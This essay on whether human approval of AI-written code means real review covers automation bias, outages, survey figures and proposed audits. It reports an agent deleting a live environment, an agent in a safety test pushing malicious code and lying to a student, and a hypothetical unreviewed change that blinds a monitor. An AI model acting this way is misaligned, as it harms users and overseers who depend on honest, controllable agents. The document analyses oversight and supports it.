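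In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies call for. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision.

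The payments company could do the same. Its sales staff can truthfully tell a chain of cafés that a person approves every change, even if that person has only six minutes. The approval rule makes the software less safe if approval catches almost nothing and the company would otherwise have kept agents away from payments code.

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the government agency that wants to adopt an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a say in the decision. A private company has no voters to consult, but it could give a large customer similar evidence by planting some faults in its pull requests and reporting how many its reviewers caught.

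His argument doesn't justify abolishing approval. A reviewer who catches a fifth of the faults is useful, as long as nobody assumes she catches them all. Software companies can also test changes and reverse many of them, which is rarely possible for a decision to keep someone in jail.

### Whether being answerable makes people check

The opposing view is that people review more carefully when they are held responsible for the result. If nobody will ask the payments reviewer about her decision, she has little reason to do the tedious work of checking someone else's code. The same reasoning applies to the company. Suppose an extra hour of review costs $100 and prevents $400 of expected losses. A company that has to cover those losses will pay for the extra hour, while one that can leave them with its customers saves $100 by skipping it.

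The firm decides how many agents to run and how much time reviewers get, which is a strong argument for making it liable. The case for holding individual reviewers accountable depends more on how people react when they expect to be questioned, which psychologists have tested.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick first measured the problem in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, compared with about 3% for students without an aid.

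*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) tested accountability as a remedy in a similar task. Some students were told they were accountable for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Other groups were accountable for something narrower, such as response time, or not accountable at all. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events that the automated aid had failed to report, and they less often followed its advice when more reliable instruments contradicted it.

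Holding reviewers accountable may therefore not help if they are accountable for the wrong thing. Reviewers who must answer for how quickly they clear the queue are more like the group accountable for response time than the group accountable for accuracy.

The results were weaker among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a related experiment with 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. Making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. But when the researchers went back over the data, pilots who said they felt accountable had double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

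The experiment had so few pilots that it could have missed a real effect. The pilots who felt accountable may have checked more because they were conscientious, rather than because they felt accountable. Airline pilots may also already feel responsible for their flights, so a researcher's instructions add little. Code reviewers at work seem closer to the pilots than to the students in this respect. They already know that their names are on the approval, so adding another signature line may not change much.

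These experiments are old, and neither involved code. Wilkins notes in a thesis on accountability and automation that most research on accountability has studied people dealing with other people. A flight simulator also gives its operator other instruments to compare with the aid. The payments reviewer has nothing similar that shows the correct rule for duplicate payments, so checking takes her much longer than reading another instrument would.

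### Which kind of accountability helps

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability sometimes reduces bias, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes it worse. People are most likely to think carefully and critically when they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it. It also helps if they don't know their audience's views, and if that audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, wants accuracy and cares more about how they reached the decision than how it turned out.

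The payments reviewer's situation meets few of these conditions. She knows what her team lead wants on Thursday afternoon, and people who know their audience's opinion often move towards it. If people question her only after a fault, they do so because of the outcome, and she has already committed herself to a decision. Lerner and Tetlock found that people in that position tend to defend their decision instead of re-examining it.

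The Linux kernel's rule does better by this standard. Contributors know before submitting a patch that an expert may ask how any part of it works, and they can't easily predict the question. However, there is no similar experiment on kernel contributors, so the idea that the rule makes them read more carefully is untested.

Accountability also doesn't give reviewers knowledge they lack. According to Lerner and Tetlock, it can correct errors caused by too little attention to the available information, but not errors caused by a lack of special training. A worried reviewer may read the ten-minute rule three times and still not know how cafés sell coffee.

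Being held responsible can push a reviewer towards the wrong work, because people who expect to justify themselves tend to prefer options that are easy to justify. An anxious reviewer might spend 20 minutes getting another passing test or a second signatory, either of which would look responsible at an inquiry, instead of working out what a payment rule in the code does.

The experiments mostly asked people to explain themselves and did not threaten their jobs, so they support asking reviewers to explain their approvals much more than punishing them for faults. Punishment might deter carelessness, but it also gives people a reason to hide mistakes. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends "blameless" inquiries after failures for this reason. Engineers still have to explain what happened, but the aim is to find causes in the system, not to punish anyone. The payments company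 would be more likely to learn about the six minutes from such an inquiry.

### Thirty changes waiting

Developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues spent a median of about three hours a week on code review. If the payments reviewer has three hours and 30 changes waiting, she has six minutes for each.

Lijo's model of checking gives a rough idea of what extra effort could achieve. If a fault takes her 20 minutes to find on average, she has a 26% chance of finding one that is present during a six-minute review. If accountability led her to double her reviewing time to six hours a week, the chance would rise to 45%. For a 90% chance, she would need about 46 minutes per change, or 23 hours for the whole queue.

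The 20 minutes is an assumption, and some of the 30 changes will be trivial, but the calculation shows that accountability is likely to help when the reviewer has time she isn't using. If she has been spending one minute on each change and the rest of the three hours on something else, the prospect of questions could raise her chance of finding a fault from 5% to 26%. It can't give her more time if she already spends all three hours reading the changes, although it may affect how she divides that time.

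The reviewer's team lead could tell her on Monday that he will pick two of the week's approvals at random and ask her how the code works. This is closer to what Lerner and Tetlock recommend than an inquiry after a fault, at least if he understands the code and wants an honest answer. She would then have good reason not to approve code she couldn't explain. In three hours she could study about four changes for 46 minutes each, so the company would have to let the other 26 wait, give them to someone else or openly release them without her approval.

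## What thin approval does to safety

Suppose the payments company releases the other 26 changes anyway, each with a silent approval. If one change in 20 is defective, the chance that at least one of the 26 is defective is roughly 74% (1 − 0.95²⁶). The harm depends on the kind of fault and how soon someone notices it.

A fault that stops shops from taking payments sets off alarms within minutes, and engineers can often end the outage by restoring the previous version of the code. A security hole sets off no such alarms, so outsiders could read shops' transactions for a year while the service runs perfectly, and the company might find out only after a theft. If a fault destroys data, restoring the old code doesn't bring the records back, so recovery depends on backups.

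Unread code can also take longer to repair. By the time the cafés notice the ten-minute rule, three weeks after release, other changes may depend on it, so the company may not be able to simply remove it. If neither the developer nor the reviewer read the code, whoever repairs it must first work out what it does. Suppose the rule has cost the cafés $50,000 over those three weeks, or about $2,400 a day. A repair that takes five days instead of one costs them roughly another $9,500.

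An investigator can blame an incident on thin approval only after establishing that a person approved the change and that a careful reviewer would probably have stopped it. AI involvement alone proves neither. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, for example, a coding agent deleted a user's home directory, which a code reviewer would never have had the chance to stop.

### The Kiro outage

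In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the Financial Times' account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

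Amazon says the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions. Customers use Cost Explorer to track their cloud spending, and none contacted Amazon about the interruption. Amazon blames a misconfigured role that gave the engineer more access than expected.

Amazon's and the Financial Times' accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved, so it accepts that they were. In the Financial Times' account, the outage required both the excessive access and the choice to delete a live environment. Whether AI's involvement was a coincidence depends on whether agents make such choices more often than engineers with the same access. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but one outage isn't enough to show whether they are.

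No second person had to approve the change, though the Financial Times reported that a second approval would normally have been required. It also reported that AWS gave the tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Neither Amazon's statement nor The Decoder's summary makes clear whether Kiro asked before this deletion, so the engineer may have approved it with a click or never seen a request. The outage is therefore better evidence about a missing second approval than about a careless second reviewer.

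A second person would have had a good chance of stopping the deletion. A plan to delete a live system is much easier to judge than 600 lines of code, and a colleague would see it without having just clicked through 50 harmless prompts.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The scope of the approval also matters. If a colleague agrees only that an engineer may work on the live system for an afternoon, the engineer's agent could still delete that system without the colleague knowing.

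The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". Because these accounts conflict, we can't tell whether a reviewer could have helped.

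The four incidents on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026 are also hard to use as evidence. Amazon disputes how far AI contributed to them, although Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC and the Financial Times both saw internal documents that originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor. Amazon also doesn't appear to have published whether anyone approved the changes, or who did.

### Two November failures not linked to AI

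In November 2026, two large systems failed on consecutive days. Roda points out in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked either failure to AI. In both cases, a routine change caused a problem that existing safeguards didn't detect or contain.

On 12 November, Microsoft's email and office services went down worldwide for almost 24 hours. Some British hospitals cancelled operations, and one consultancy estimated the economic losses at about $7 billion, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Microsoft attributed the outage to "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI".

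The fault dated from July, when Microsoft updated the gateway servers that direct traffic to its services. Under heavy load, too many tasks could wait for the same locked resource, and the server would stop responding. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna as saying the company had released the update in stages over several weeks and run it worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's load tests missed the fault because they used different traffic and mostly weaker machines, and the problem was worse on machines with more processor cores.

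On the day of the outage, Microsoft Teams moved its traffic back to these servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service. The extra load triggered the fault. As servers failed, their traffic overloaded the others, and the barriers meant to contain such a failure didn't work. Restoring earlier code wasn't enough to end the outage, because the fault had been there for months. Engineers had to disconnect the servers in batches, install a fix and restart them.

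An expert in this kind of fault might have noticed it in July by reading the update. But she couldn't have learned from the code that the tests had used the wrong machines. She would have had to ask, and Microsoft could have fixed the tests without any reviewer.

On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the United States for more than four hours. Its contractor L3Harris was installing a router in Arkansas, and the work flooded the FAA's network with traffic, disrupting 17 of the country's 22 regional air traffic control centres. "We had a bad installation," FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). Technicians had already failed to install the router in October. In November, a technician continued despite trouble configuring it,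 unaware of a defect in the main fibre-optic line.

L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) adds that 68 devices of the same model were already running elsewhere and that L3Harris had not explained why this one caused so much trouble. In early December, the transportation secretary asked for an independent investigation.

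If the technician had needed a colleague's approval to try again, the colleague might have asked why the first attempt hadn't worked. That could have prevented the failure, but the FAA had also left itself without an independent backup, because its backup communications ran on the same network.

The FAA failure also shows that the timing of an outage can mislead. Three days earlier, the agency had expanded an AI system for planning air traffic to the whole country. A count of failures that occurred soon after AI was introduced would have included this one, although officials did not link the two. Large systems failed after routine changes long before coding agents existed, so an outage at a company that uses AI is weak evidence against AI unless someone traces the outage to it.

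### What surveys of AI-written code can show

Some of the most alarming figures on AI-written code come from companies that sell fixes for its faults. The figures may still be right, but the comparisons behind them should be checked carefully.

Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports on a survey of technology leaders by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems. In the survey, AI-written code had close to twice as many critical problems in live use as human-written code that colleagues had reviewed. Most teams also said they often released AI-written code without checking it line by line, so the comparison mixes the effect of who wrote the code with the effect of whether anyone reviewed it.

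Suppose AI systems and people produce faults at the same rate, and review removes half of them. If firms review only the human-written code, the AI-written code will end up with twice as many faults. If missing review explains New Relic's result, firms could avoid much of the harm by reviewing AI-written code as carefully as human-written code.

The leaders in this survey also rated the quality of AI-written code at submission higher than that of their own staff's code, praising its clean structure and lack of obvious bugs. A reviewer who judges code by those qualities will probably approve it quickly. But the faults tended to appear in unusual cases, such as when several tasks ran at once, and a reviewer can't spot them from a tidy layout.

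Undo, which sells debugging software, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Of these, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*).

But large companies have incidents whether or not they use AI. If AI writes half of a company's code and the company has five incidents in six months, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) that at least one involves AI-written code, even if that code is no more likely to fail than human-written code. The 81% figure is therefore very weak evidence about whether AI makes software less reliable.

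Undo's survey also found that 35% of AI-written code reached live systems before engineering teams fully understood it. This figure is closer to a measure of thin approval, but leaders can only estimate what their teams understand. Teams also don't fully understand all the code their colleagues write. Engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Undo's chief technology officer, Mark Williamson, argues that engineers who maintain code that an agent produced in seconds may never learn it as well as a human author would have. He has a product to sell, but his argument is consistent with the trial by Shen and Tamkin, in which AI users scored lower on a quiz.

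The security company Veracode found vulnerabilities in 45% of AI-generated code, according to IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*. That is a good reason to check such code before releasing it, but without the same test on human-written code, the figure doesn't show that AI systems write less secure software than people do.

Academic research is less alarming but incomplete. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts did not rise as a share of pull requests, and another comparison found that AI-written solutions to programming exercises can have fewer bugs. But the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests, some of them because they were faulty. None of these studies compares how often serious faults reach users with and without a person reading the changes.

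Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues that would help fill this gap. An organisation would look back at its defects and record how much human and automated review each had received. It would also track how often defects occurred and how long they took to discover, separating serious ones from minor ones. The results would come too late to prevent those defects.

The results could also mislead because reviewers tend to spend more time on risky changes, which may fail more often even after a careful review. Review could then look useless or even harmful. A firm could avoid this by randomly choosing which changes get an extra careful review. If such reviews cut the share of changes with a serious fault from 2% to 1%, the firm would need about 2,300 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged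 about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could have collected enough in a few weeks.

### Malicious code that people stopped

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests what AI models could do in an attacker's hands. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test with an agent that ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and pressed the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

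A student with no role in the project also helped. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* carries a Reuters interview with Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to after more than 20 failed internship applications. He recognised the pull request as malicious and posted a public warning. He stood by it despite insistent replies that he was wrong, and thought he was arguing with a human attacker.

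In this case, an AI system wrote the code and human review prevented harm. If the maintainer had approved the code without reading it, the malicious code could have reached anyone who installed the next version. The maintainer had the power to refuse, which an employee with a deadline might have lacked. Demir had no formal power over the change. Like the engineer from another team who happens to spot the ten-minute rule, he acted as a check without being assigned to, and he could do so only because the project was public.

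AISI tested the agents under unusual conditions, with open access to the internet and with the filters that model developers use against cyber misuse switched off. It ran the test 122 times with several models and found unsanctioned actions in ten runs. It found no evidence of real-world harm, and it is unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

AISI reviewed all 122 runs, so the refusal is not a favorable case picked from a larger, unexamined set. But it is a response to only one serious attempt. Even if reviewers stopped just one such attempt in ten, they would have had a 10% chance of stopping this one. AISI warns that the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

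An honest mistake can also be harder to argue against than malicious code. Once someone has shown that a change contains malware, there is little left to argue about, but the payments reviewer would have to persuade colleagues that a tidy rule, written to solve a real problem, would also reject genuine purchases.

### Unread code inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories write code that trains, tests and monitors their models. If a fault in this code affects how a model learns, correcting the code doesn't fix a model that has already been trained, whereas a payments company can fix a faulty rule by releasing a new version. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the laboratory may have to retrain the model, which is expensive, and that it may not be able to detect the flaw at all.

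Suppose an agent writes a program to remove test questions from a model's training data, but the program misses reworded questions. The model learns the answers and its test scores go up. Nobody has an obvious reason to investigate a good result, so the team may believe the model is more capable than it is. If the team then uses that model to grade the next model's work, it will trust those grades more than it should.

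Monitoring code has a similar weakness. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of agents' harmful actions. Someone then approves a change without reading it, and the change hides a fifth of those actions from the monitor, which now flags only 72% (0.9 × 0.8). Alarms fall by a fifth, and the laboratory could easily conclude that its agents are behaving better.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic also predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. A laboratory could remove this bottleneck by hiring more reviewers, slowing its agents or asking people to read less, but only the last is both cheap and fast.

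Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work. These figures cover all research and development work, so they don't measure how much code people leave unread.

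Bodkin and colleagues say the definition of "leads" doesn't require the person to understand the work. They are right about the wording, but nobody can correct an agent's course without knowing something about where it should be heading. A researcher who notices that an experiment is testing the wrong idea is exercising some oversight, even if she hasn't read the code. She could still miss the data program that leaves in reworded test questions, because the experiment would seem to be going well.

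Some people at the laboratories describe reading much less code than they used to. The OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that there was really no choice but to have another copy of the company's model Astra read and use the first copy's output. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. His colleague Daniel Selsam wrote that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models.

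Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published a list of steps in adopting AI and placed Anthropic on the third, moving towards the fourth. Bodkin and colleagues summarise the third step as automated development, with automatic reviews and controls on what goes into the agents, while people step in only for exceptions. At the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents itself. This approach depends on something recognising an exception and alerting a person. In the example of the faulty monitor, nobody would see the actions that most needed a person's attention.

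These accounts come from individuals and may not describe how either company handles its most sensitive code. Laboratories also have reasons not to read all of their code. Researchers throw away the code for many experiments soon after running them, and a fault that makes a model noticeably worse will usually show up in its test results. Careful reading matters most for code that stays in use after a single experiment, or code whose faults would make the results look better.

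Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how productive their staff are and how much work their agents do, and OpenAI also reports how often people intervene. Bodkin and colleagues argue that none of these measures what the staff understand. A low intervention rate could mean that the agents are doing well or that nobody is following their work closely enough to object. Even a high rate could come from people who never read the code and just tell the agent to try again when something fails.

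In 2024, AI scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety stated that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A researcher who approves Claude's changes to the next model's training code without reading them might still satisfy that wording. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless, which goes slightly too far, because even an unread approval gives someone a chance to stop the work and records who let it continue. But such approval gives little protection against a fault nobody has noticed.

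Outsiders also lack the chance that Demir had, because a laboratory's training code is usually private. Regulation that applies only when a company releases a model may come too late. Laboratories use models such as Mythos and Astra internally before releasing them, so a model may already have helped write its successor's code by the time it is released.

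## Ways to make approval depend on understanding

Requiring approvers to understand a change does not by itself give them more time or knowledge. Reviewers can lack time, understanding or the authority to refuse a change, and a useful measure has to address at least one of these.

Organisations already use some of the measures below, while others are only proposals. No controlled trial appears to have shown that any of them reduces the number of faults in AI-written code that reach users.

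| Measure | What it mainly supplies | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review of risky changes only | Time | Sorting the changes correctly | Common in loose forms, but the detailed version is untested |
| Contributors must explain their code | Understanding | Contributors' time | Common in open source, with only a correlation on its effects |
| Oral audits of sampled work | Understanding, and authority to halt | About 45 auditor hours per audit | No trial yet |
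| One owner for a batch or system | Authority | A senior engineer's time | Argument only |
| Limits on size and open pull requests | Time | Slower output | In use, effects not measured |
| Planted faults | A measurement of how well reviewers check | Writing and removing the faults | Used in experiments, apparently not yet tested on working code reviewers |
| Staged release | Time to find faults after approval | Slower release, better monitoring | Long in use, but misses some faults |

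### Careful review for risky changes

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents, and half said they required additional human review for high-risk changes. Requiring extra review only for those changes reserves time for the ones that matter most, as long as someone can identify them.

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, turns the idea into a procedure for banks and other regulated firms. Before an agent starts a task, software rates the task on four criteria:

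- **Regulatory impact:** whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function. Kang calls such functions "strategic". The Bank of Thailand's policy on AI, for example, includes the approval of loans and transfers.
- **Customer proximity:** whether the code affects customers directly, supports something that does, or is purely internal.
- **Reversibility:** whether the firm can undo the change without harming customers.
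- **Data sensitivity:** whether the task involves personal data.

The ratings put the task in one of three tiers.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Strategic functions, such as the threshold for approving a loan | Other code that affects customers directly, or indirectly if it involves personal data or is irreversible | The rest, such as a new field in an internal log |
| What a person does | Approves the approach before the agent writes code, then authorises release | Authorises release | Nothing, unless monitoring raises an alarm |
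| Record of the human decision | Name, times, reasons, any changes made and a signed authorisation | Name and a signed authorisation | None |

In every tier, the firm also keeps the classification, a trace of the agent's work, the results of tests and security scans, and monitoring records.

The early approval in Tier 1 is the most promising part. A reviewer who reads "treat matching payments within ten minutes as duplicates" in a plan is more likely to object than one who has to find the rule in nine files, but this helps only if the plan mentions the rule.

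Kang estimates that a firm would keep about 91% of the speed of agents working without these controls. The estimate comes from a model, not from data on a firm that has tried them. The model assumes that 70% of tasks fall in Tier 3 and run at 98% of full speed, 20% fall in Tier 2 at 85%, and 10% fall in Tier 1 at 55%. A payments company would probably have far more high-risk work. If half of its tasks were in Tier 1 and half in Tier 2, it would work at about two-thirds of full speed, assuming the same speed for each tier.

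### When a risky change gets the wrong label

The payments change could easily end up in Tier 3. It is meant to handle requests that a shop's system resends, which sounds like routine infrastructure work, and one of Kang's Tier 3 examples is adding retry logic to an internal build system. If the classifier rates the payments change as internal and easy to reverse, no person will look at it, which would be worse than even a six-minute review.

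To label the change correctly, someone has to realise that this code decides whether a customer pays. Anyone who realises that is already close to finding the fault, so a firm may mislabel the changes it understands least.

Mislabelling can cancel much of the benefit of careful review. If reviewers catch 80% of the faults in the risky changes they see, but a quarter of the faulty changes go to Tier 3 by mistake, the firm catches only 60% of the faults (0.8 × 0.75) before release. A quicker review of every change would do better if it caught 65%.

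Kang acknowledges that the scheme fails when the information about a task is wrong and the classifier is confident in it. If the classifier is unsure, the task is supposed to go to Tier 1. But the published procedure first checks whether the code affects customers directly, and if it does, assigns Tier 2 and stops. So when the classifier is unsure about a change that affects customers directly, the task goes to Tier 2 instead of Tier 1.

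The lowest tier, Tier 3, also has a gap. An internal task that permanently deletes employees' personal data meets none of the conditions for Tier 2, so it goes to Tier 3 unless the classifier's result is uncertain or it finds a link to a strategic function. Yet Kang describes Tier 3 as being for tasks with low risk on every criterion. Both gaps are easy to fix, but a firm should look for others before it relies on the labels. Kang sensibly recommends first running the classifier alongside human judgement, without using its results to make decisions.

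A type of task can also move down a tier after at least 20 clean releases in a row, with no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from the compliance department. Twenty is a small number, because if one release in ten were faulty, there would still be a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of 20 clean ones in a row, even if monitoring noticed every fault. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it also keeps the rejection rate below 5%, so careless approval would help a task qualify for less review.

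### Rules that contributors must explain their code

Some open-source projects make the person who submits code responsible for understanding it. One example is LLVM, whose tools many programming languages use to turn code into machine instructions. LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything it produces before asking anyone else to. They must also be able to answer questions about the work and must label contributions that contain a lot of AI-generated material. AI agents may not post code or comments without a person's approval. Nobody may use AI to fix the simple problems set aside for newcomers to learn from.

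Reid Kleckner drafted the policy. According to It's FOSS, his first proposal limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests, and used vague phrases such as "owning the contribution". The later version spelled out the duties to review the code and answer questions about it. Kleckner (2026), in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, reported positive feedback from the project's council in January. The current policy has no line limit and only advises newcomers to start with small changes they fully understand.

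The policy also makes it easier to refuse a contribution, because the maintainer doesn't have to find a fault in the code first. A maintainer who thinks a contribution breaks the rules can paste in a standard reply asking the contributor to justify it. If the contributor doesn't improve it, the maintainer can ask moderators to lock the conversation.

Similar rules are common. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 AI policies from popular open-source projects. About 83% permitted or encouraged AI-assisted code, and 67% required a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing or understanding the work. The browser extension Gemini Voyager is an exception, telling contributors they don't need to understand every line. By contrast, according to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), the terminal program Ghostty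 tells people not to contribute if they can't explain their changes without AI.

Much less is known about whether the rules work. LLVM doesn't appear to have published any figures on the effects of its policy. The nearest evidence is a study by Chen and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise. It found that projects that adopted explicit AI policies had more disclosure of AI use, richer discussion in reviews and differences in code quality. Projects with unusually careful maintainers may be more likely to write a policy, so the policy may not have caused these differences. More disclosure also doesn't mean that contributors understand more.

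A contributor can have an AI system write the explanation as well as the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), reviewers who found AI-written pull requests harder to approve said this was partly because they doubted the explanations. They also said they would delay or block a merge if the evidence was incomplete. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." In the study by Hora and colleagues, 28% of the policies banned AI from comments and discussions, but maintainers will often struggle to tell whether AI wrote a fluent reply.

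A company can avoid this by asking in person. At 500 lines an hour, the payments developer would need 72 minutes to read the agent's 600 lines before asking for a review. That is significant extra work, but it falls on the person who chose to use the agent, and the reviewer gets somebody who can answer questions about the ten minutes.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter test for leading AI laboratories, called a comprehension audit. Outside auditors spend about two weeks learning how the laboratory works, then choose a piece of its research to examine, such as a change to how a model is trained, which may include many pull requests. The auditors study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has much time to prepare.

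The meeting is an oral examination of perhaps 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display code, but not to analyse it or answer questions. Someone on the team must be able to answer for each important part of the work, though it needn't be the same person each time. The auditors try to judge what the team understood when it did the work, not what it has learned since.

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the laboratory has to stop releasing anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. Repeated failures suspend the unit's right to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases. A team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The audits therefore also provide the authority to stop a release, which a reviewer facing a deadline may lack.

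In one invented example, a team builds a tool that compares training runs and automatically promotes the best model. The team lead explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the lead says the tool excludes it. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so the tool could promote a model from a failed run. The team fails the audit, although a person had reviewed every pull request and all the tests had passed.

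An audit tests whether people understand their work rather than whether the work is right. In a second example, an engineer can't justify leaving out an odd test result, but the team passes because it knows what it did and recognises the weakness when asked. A payments developer who could explain the ten-minute rule perfectly and thought it sensible might also pass, unless an auditor asked about the second coffee.

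### How many audits are enough

An auditor who picks work at random can calculate how many audits are needed. Let p be the share of work that would fail. One audit finds no failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent audits all find none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance D of catching at least one failure is therefore

D = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − p).

If 25% of the work would fail and the auditor wants a 99% chance of catching at least one failure, n is 16.01, so the auditor needs 17 audits. The table gives the number of audits for other values.

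| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of catching one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Catching one failure doesn't show that a quarter of the work would fail. Even if only 5% would fail, 17 audits would have a 58% chance of catching at least one failure. The auditors would need to investigate further to tell whether the failure rate is as high as 25%.

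The formula assumes that auditors choose work at random and that failures are independent, but failures probably cluster, because a team that doesn't understand one part of its system may not understand other parts. If a quarter of teams understood none of their work and the rest understood all of it, 17 audits of one randomly chosen team would have only a 25% chance of catching a failure. Spreading the audits across teams avoids this problem.

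It also assumes that an audit never misses a lack of understanding. If auditors recognised only 60% of failures, the effective rate would fall from 25% to 15%, and they would need 29 audits instead of 17. Good talkers and well-coached teams could push the number of audits needed higher. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and unexpected follow-up questions to expose rehearsed answers, which is reasonable but untested.

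The researchers have proposed a pilot of at least 22 audits. Not counting onboarding, it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, or roughly 45 and seven hours per audit. The pilot wouldn't impose any binding halts. If it found no gaps in understanding, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits had failed to detect the gaps. The researchers acknowledge this and would also measure other things, including whether two auditors grade the same team alike.

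Auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access may be reluctant to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues say the strongest remedy is mandatory auditing in which the laboratory can't choose its auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

At the payments company, the team lead's spot checks on two of the reviewer's approvals a week would be a much smaller version of this. After nine weeks, he would have checked 18. If she couldn't explain a quarter of her approvals and he can recognise a bad answer, he would have a 99% chance of catching at least one she can't explain.

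### One owner for a whole batch

Romanchuk and Bondar say a firm can make someone responsible for a whole batch or system if it won't slow its agents down or leave decisions to automated systems. This restores human responsibility, but the firm has to create a new role and accept that some faults will get through.

Suppose the payments company makes one engineer the owner of the 200 changes it releases each week. She decides how the agents work, what they may change, which tests they must pass and whether the week's release goes ahead, but she no longer approves each change.

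The title alone doesn't solve the problem. To have what Romanchuk and Bondar call capacity, she would need to know how the system fits together and what shops use it for. She would also need the power to delay a release, cut the number of agents and pay for better tests, and enough time to use that power. If she can't delay a release, her main role is to take the blame.

She also needs to know how often her process fails. Suppose she carefully reads 30 randomly chosen changes out of the 200 and finds no faults. Assuming she never misses one, she can be 95% confident only that no more than 17 of the 200 are faulty. She would have to combine results over many weeks to show that fewer than 1% of changes were faulty, and start again if the company substantially changed its agents or tests.

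Romanchuk and Bondar do not test this arrangement. Sumner's rewrite of Bun comes closest to an example, but he had the old program's tests to check the new version against. Few owners of a weekly batch of new features will have a similar way to check them.

### Limits on size and open pull requests

Limiting how much agents can submit is the simplest way to slow them to their reviewers' pace. More than half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. A size limit gives reviewers less to review at once, though splitting a change can hide how its parts work together.

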